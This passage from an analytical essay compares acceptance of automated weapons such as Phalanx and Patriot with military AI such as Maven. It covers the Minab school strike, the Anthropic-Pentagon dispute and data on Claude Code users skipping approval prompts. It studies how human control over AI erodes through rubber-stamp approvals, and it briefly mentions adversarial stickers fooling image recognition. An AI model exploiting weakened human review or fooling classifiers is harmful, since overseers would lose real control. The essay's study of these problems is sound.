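Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* offers a related defence that depends less on the record. Schraagen, who studies how people work with machines, borrows from the idea of "bounded rationality", which holds that people reason only within limits. A gun like Phalanx has bounded autonomy because people switch it on, set limits within its target profile and can disable it. Schraagen argues that these boundaries make meaningful human control possible, but concedes that the guns will also destroy friendly targets that match their criteria. The boundaries make the weapon predictable, but that helps only if the people nearby know what the boundaries are.

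### Wood's case that advance limits are control

Wood (2026), a technology ethicist, goes further and argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody supervises after launch. A standard that requires a person to control each attack as it happens also rules out anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades and few people object to. Wood calls such standards bans "in disguise".

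In Wood's account, people can exercise control beforehand in three main ways:

1. **Equipment.** A weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away.
2. **Place and time.** A commander can choose an area and an hour in which the weapon is unlikely to meet civilians.
3. **Target settings.** Operators can decide which sensors must agree before the weapon attacks, or load a list of markings it must not attack.

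Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A responsible commander would keep it away from building sites, or use it at night when the bulldozers are parked. Nobody watches the attack, but the commander's decisions have removed most of the ways it could go wrong. Borrowing terms from Sean Welsh, Wood says people need to be in the "policy loop", where they set the rules, but not necessarily in the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. A weapon used like this extends its user's will. It could still cause unwanted results, as could a grenade thrown into a building, but Wood does not think such risk amounts to a loss of control.

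Several older weapons do well by this standard. A navy that laid CAPTOR in deep water knew roughly what might pass, and gunners who fire BONUS at tanks they have just located know that its search will last only seconds. Harpy is harder to justify because it may search for hours, and land mines are harder still because they may remain active after the war ends.

Patriot did badly in 2003 even though it had a crew. Its criteria were too broad, and its crews did not know enough about its weaknesses. Wood insists that users must be competent, so by that standard this would be a failure of control. Wood also warns that people who make the final choice themselves can still hand over their judgement by deferring to a machine's recommendation. By that reasoning, the crew who approved the shot at the Tornado may have had less control than a crew laying CAPTOR, though only the Patriot crew approved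 a particular attack.

Bode and Watts would largely agree with that criticism of Patriot, but they disagree with Wood about the remedy. They think limits on targets and places are necessary but not sufficient, and that what the operator can understand and do at the moment of attack is decisive. Which view is right for a given weapon depends largely on how much the situation can change between the last human decision and the attack. Very little changes in the four seconds that BONUS searches, but in busy airspace a sensible limit may become wrong within hours.

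Wood says the argument is not a case for using such weapons. It excludes weapons that keep learning in the field and assumes that armed forces act in good faith. Assuming good faith is reasonable when writing rules, since no rule restrains people who ignore it. But control that depends on competence can weaken without anyone intending it. The Army acted in good faith when it cut Patriot training after the 1991 Gulf War, because it thought the system worked.

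### How little six weapons can prove

Six cases are too few to show how much each of the nine explanations matters. Phalanx fits most of them because it faces fast missiles, shoots at machines, works mainly at sea, defends its ship, and is not known to have killed anyone by mistake in combat. Any of these facts could explain why it drew so little scrutiny. CAPTOR and Harpy are more informative because they are not defensive and don't have to react quickly, but people may have ignored them because no one has confirmed that either attacked anything by itself in war.

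Choosing cases by outcome causes another problem. Bode and Watts deliberately included systems that had shot down airliners. This is a sensible way to learn how disasters happen, but it can't show how often they happen, because the sample leaves out successful engagements and shots that operators stopped. Work's history has the opposite weakness, since it concentrates on weapons that did what their users wanted.

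Patriot in 2003 is a rare case in which the total number of engagements is known, but there were only 11, two of them mistakes. If those engagements were independent trials, the true error rate could plausibly be anything from about 2 to 52 percent. A third mistake nearly occurred on 25 March, when a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot, who had only a radar warning to go on, attacked the battery. That incident is not counted among the 11 engagements because the battery did not fire.

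The record of public debate is also lopsided, because most of the criticism that historians can trace comes from American and British hearings, audits and newspapers. The Soviet Union had the AK-630 and Drozd in service by the early 1980s, but its citizens could not have organised a campaign against them, so their silence is not evidence that they accepted the weapons.

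## Whether AI is being accepted in the same way

The older weapons suggest four predictions about how armed forces will take up AI:

1. Autonomy enters through urgent defence, where nobody has time to approve each shot.
2. A person stays formally in charge while the time and information for each decision shrink.
3. After a failure, officials blame the operators or the data.
4. Uses spread to new targets and places without a fresh decision.

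These predictions are based on the history, so only newer evidence can test them. Much of that evidence comes from 2026, when the United States used AI to help find targets in a war and its government had a public dispute with a company that supplied the AI.

### Defence against drones and missiles

Cheap attack drones have recreated the problem that led navies to buy Phalanx, because they arrive in large numbers and leave defenders little time to respond. After Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Poland and Romania began to deploy Merops, an American system that launches small interceptor drones. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that Merops can identify drones and close in on them, and that it uses AI to navigate when jamming cuts off satellite signals and communications. An interceptor that navigates this way does not necessarily choose its own target,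 but jamming gives its users the same reason to automate more that it gave drone makers in Ukraine.

American rules already make room for such weapons. The Pentagon's directive would exempt a base's counter-drone gun from senior review, as it exempts Phalanx.

The need for urgent defence is also used to argue for AI in general. In early December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, a hypothetical question in which hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's AI could help to stop them. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amodei's answer outraged Michael. The scenario extends the argument for Phalanx from a ship to a country. It is hard to argue with, but it poorly represents what the Pentagon was buying.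 Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text. Armies use such models to summarise reports and plan, while Aegis and Patriot have had automatic modes for missiles since the 1980s.

Reformers make the same exception. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, except for defensive systems that must respond faster.

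The first prediction therefore holds for counter-drone weapons, but this is weak evidence of carelessness, because attack drones carry no crew and automation is easiest to justify in defence against fast attacks. The main danger is to friendly aircraft in the same sky. The prediction fails for the AI system that has mattered most in war so far, which began as a way to save analysts' time.

### Maven and the time for each decision

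The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because drones were sending back more video than its analysts could watch. Engineers trained software to pick out objects of interest, and people decided what to do about them. The current version, the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir, does much more. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive, told Schneider in March 2026, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that it is a dashboard for senior commanders that combines classified and public information about an enemy's forces and may generate increasingly specific recommendations.

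Maven is used in the steps before an attack, when someone decides what an object is and whether it belongs on a target list. It does not fire anything, and by the usual labels it keeps a human in the loop and isn't a weapon. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, treats such "decision support systems" as the latest stage in a development that runs from air defences through loitering munitions. In all three, people still authorise attacks, but the speed and complexity of the system weaken their control.

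Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. That rate is weak evidence of how carefully anyone checked the targets. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Planners had probably also prepared many of the targets before the war. Nobody has published how many people reviewed the list or how long they took.

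The quality of a reviewer's information matters at least as much as the time they have. If 99 percent of Maven's proposals were right, a day with 1,000 of them would still leave ten mistakes for people to catch. A reviewer who checks a proposal on the dashboard that made it will probably see the same mistake, as the officers of USS Gettysburg did when they relied on a wrong label in Aegis. To catch it, the reviewer needs a second source, such as a recent photograph or someone who knows the place.

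A minimum decision time would solve only part of the problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation bases its five-second minimum partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. According to the group, people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and they gain little after about seven. But recognising traffic through a windscreen is easier than judging a symbol on a screen. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, well over the five-second minimum.

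*Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025), from Bode's group, proposes a definition of human agency for the person in charge. That person must be able to understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that affects how the system is used. The group drew on surveys, interviews and workshops with 47 experts, including soldiers, lawyers and engineers. The practices it lists include interfaces that let users notice when a system is not working as planned, and a rule that AI should not reduce a human decision to a veto or a nominal approval.

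Based on the published evidence, the second prediction is probably right about Maven. Commanders approved attacks faster than they could have without the software, and Americans for Responsible Innovation considers it unclear whether analysts had the capacity to question its proposals. But the case is incomplete without evidence about individual decisions, and the best place to find that evidence is an investigation that the Pentagon has not published.

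### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an air strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

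The Pentagon's investigators opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but they have said nothing publicly about the cause. In July CNN reported that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

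In press reports that Newsweek summarises, American officials, most of them unnamed, blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. As of September the military had not formally accepted responsibility for the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once ran the command responsible for the region, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this is an informed guess because he has no role in the inquiry.

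Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such attacks and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one, The Next Web reported.

These statements could all be true, and it would still be unclear why nobody noticed that the site was a school. Maven may have proposed it as a target because an old record marked it as military, the software may have worked as designed, and a person may then have approved the strike. A human also made the final decision to shoot down Flight 655 in 1988.

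The third prediction fits Minab only in part. Outdated intelligence is a fault in the data, and ignoring warnings is a human fault. But officials also cited reliance on AI, which the Navy's investigators of 1988 and the American investigators of 2003 did not treat as the main problem. That explanation is ambiguous, because it can mean that the system led its users to trust it too much or that they were lazy. A Ukrainian drone developer took the first view in March, telling Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, that the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

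The remedy followed the older pattern more closely. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). After 2003 the Army likewise added checks to Patriot and kept the automatic mode. More AI could be sensible if it compares the target list with recent imagery, since a program that flags every site whose records are years old might have flagged the school. But if the checking program uses the same records as the program that proposes the targets, it will confirm any errors in them.

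Senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 11 March with questions about the strike, less than two weeks after it happened.

### New uses for the same system

Maven's history supports the fourth prediction. Its first image-recognition software was trained mainly on pictures from the Middle East, particularly Afghanistan. After Russia's invasion in 2022, American analysts tried to use it to follow refugee movements in Ukraine, but it did not work well there. To fix this, satellite images of Ukraine were added to the training data, as Americans for Responsible Innovation recounts. Maven began by sorting video, but by 2026 it was helping to choose targets in a major war, reportedly with Claude, a general-purpose language model, built in. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported that the military had already used Claude in January during the raid to capture Venezuela's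 president, Nicolás Maduro.

Few rules would have forced anyone to reconsider at each of these steps. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires a new review when a weapon's software, mission or targets change substantially, but it applies to weapons, and Maven only proposes targets. Horowitz told Schneider that separate guidance on the use of force, written by lawyers and tied to the law of war, determines how far people take part in such decisions. That guidance concerns whether a commander has judged an attack lawful, not whether a program trained for one task is fit for another.

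Unlike the earlier spread of automated weapons, this one is deliberate. The Army brought Phalanx ashore in 2005 to protect bases under fire. In January 2026 the Pentagon published an AI strategy calling for adoption at "wartime speed", and on 1 May it signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their models on its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). The decision was public, but it was to adopt AI quickly almost everywhere, which leaves each particular use to whoever finds it convenient.

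### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute over Claude is the best evidence that AI is not being accepted as quietly as the older automated weapons were. No manufacturer of those weapons is known to have publicly fought a customer over how much the machine should decide.

In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model available on the military's classified systems. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic and three other leading AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic was willing to loosen its terms but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

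The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations an army may carry out. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. The piece argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a military that depends on a company's model needs to know it will be available when needed. The argument has some force for software, because an AI company may go on shaping its product through updates and terms of use, whereas a navy that has bought a Phalanx can use it however it likes.

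Anthropic's case on weapons was mainly about reliability. Horowitz says the company thought language models were not ready to run autonomous weapons, but did not object to such weapons in principle. He agrees that the models were not ready, and adds that the Pentagon was not trying to build weapons run by them, so the two sides were arguing about a request nobody had made. He also faults Anthropic for the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", since "nobody knows what they mean". A broad reading of the phrase would include Phalanx in automatic mode.

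OpenAI accepted softer terms than Anthropic's. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, committed to "human responsibility for the use of force". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* describes this as close to existing Pentagon policy and short of Anthropic's red line. A commander who switches on an automatic mode is responsible for what it hits, so OpenAI's wording would allow an autonomous weapon, which Anthropic's would not.

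On 27 February, the day before the war began, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. President Trump and Hegseth also told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. But the Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, a contradiction the company pointed out in court.

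Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the results conflict:

| Court | Decision | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in California | On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government | Still in effect in late September, with no later change reported |
| Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | On 25 September the judges upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request is pending |

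In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin called the record supporting the government's actions "slim". She held that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, and ABC News took the headline of *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) from her ruling. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had enough evidence to think that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product is not a supply chain risk under the law, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's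 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

The dispute made autonomy in weapons front-page news, which Phalanx never did. But the two courts ruled on free speech, procurement law and the limits of a cabinet secretary's power, much as Congress in 1974 discussed the price of Phalanx and its faulty radar. Neither court had to decide whether a machine should select targets. The dispute was also about weapons that did not yet exist. Anthropic's exclusion did not cover AI that proposes targets for a person to approve, and Maven was reportedly using Claude for this while the lawyers prepared their filings. The companies and the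 Pentagon all accepted that a person's final approval makes the use of AI acceptable, and Minab calls that assumption into question.

Polls also suggest that AI will not gain acceptance unnoticed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC survey published in October 2026, found that 64 percent of American adults held that view, while 8 percent thought development was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data. Both questions were about AI in general, and people who fear for their jobs or for humanity may never have heard of target lists. The polls therefore show that critics would have an audience, but not that the public has formed a view on Maven.

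### Software agents that ask permission

Bode told Ruigrok (2026), in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, that she worries people who accept reduced human control in war will come to accept it in policing, welfare or employment. Acceptance in those areas could also spread to war, or the same habit could arise separately wherever a machine is usually right. Researchers could check these possibilities using AI agents that write software, which record when a person approved an action.

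Schneider, who interviewed Horowitz, described the habit from his own experience. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, kept asking for permission to act, and he kept pressing the key for yes. He then looked up how to stop the questions and found a setting that accepts everything. He said it had been "totally fine so far".

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, reports that new users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops and waits for its user. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January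 2026.

In the language of weapons, Claude Code users move from in the loop to on the loop as they gain experience, without being ordered to. John Hawley saw a similar change in Patriot crews, who became more trusting with each day that passed without a mistake. But his operators grew passive, while experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often and seem to have replaced routine approval with watching and stepping in. Unlike Phalanx, Claude Code can also ask for help, and on the most complex tasks it does so more than twice as often as people interrupt it.

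The comparison has limits. The figures come from the company that sells the agent, and people who trusted it from the start may have used it more, rather than coming to trust it through use. Programmers also learn from their mistakes more easily than gunners do, because they can run the program, see it fail and restore an earlier version. A Patriot crew in peacetime may go years without finding out whether its trust is justified, and may discover that it was misplaced only after a pilot has been killed.

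### Fixed rules and learned systems

Phalanx applies three tests to a radar contact, and an engineer can work out afterwards why it fired. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that this is the main way it differs from current AI. Engineers train a modern system on examples instead of writing its rules, so they often can't say why it classified an object as it did, or predict how it will behave when conditions differ from the examples. The system may then be wrong without indicating any uncertainty. An enemy can exploit this, as researchers showed when they made image-recognition software mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign by sticking tape on the sign.

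The older weapons were less predictable in practice than this contrast suggests, and their rules were clear mainly in hindsight. Nobody expected Jarrett's gun to lock on to drifting chaff, or Patriot to report a missile that didn't exist. But their narrow settings limited the damage. Phalanx could misjudge only objects in the air or on the water within a few kilometres of it, whereas a system like Maven can propose any building in a country as a target.

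This weakens Wood's defence of autonomous weapons more than it weakens the case for Phalanx. Wood relies on people to set limits in advance, but a commander can keep an anti-tank weapon away from bulldozers only after learning that it mistakes them for tanks. A learned system can make an open-ended range of such mistakes, and testing can find some but not all of them.

Learned systems may also do better than the old ones. Horowitz points out that a radar-homing missile from the 1980s would hit a radar on the roof of a school. A system trained on images could in principle recognise the school and abort the attack, if its makers had trained it to do so and its users wanted it to.

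Experience with an older weapon also accumulates, because the weapon changes slowly. The Navy could learn from the Yugiri incident in 1996 about guns that would be much the same in 1998. This was already less true of Patriot, whose crews repeated familiar mistakes when upgraded software surprised them. AI companies replace their models within months, and each new model may fail in different situations from the last. A commander who has come to trust Maven after a year of good proposals may have based that trust on a version that has since been replaced.
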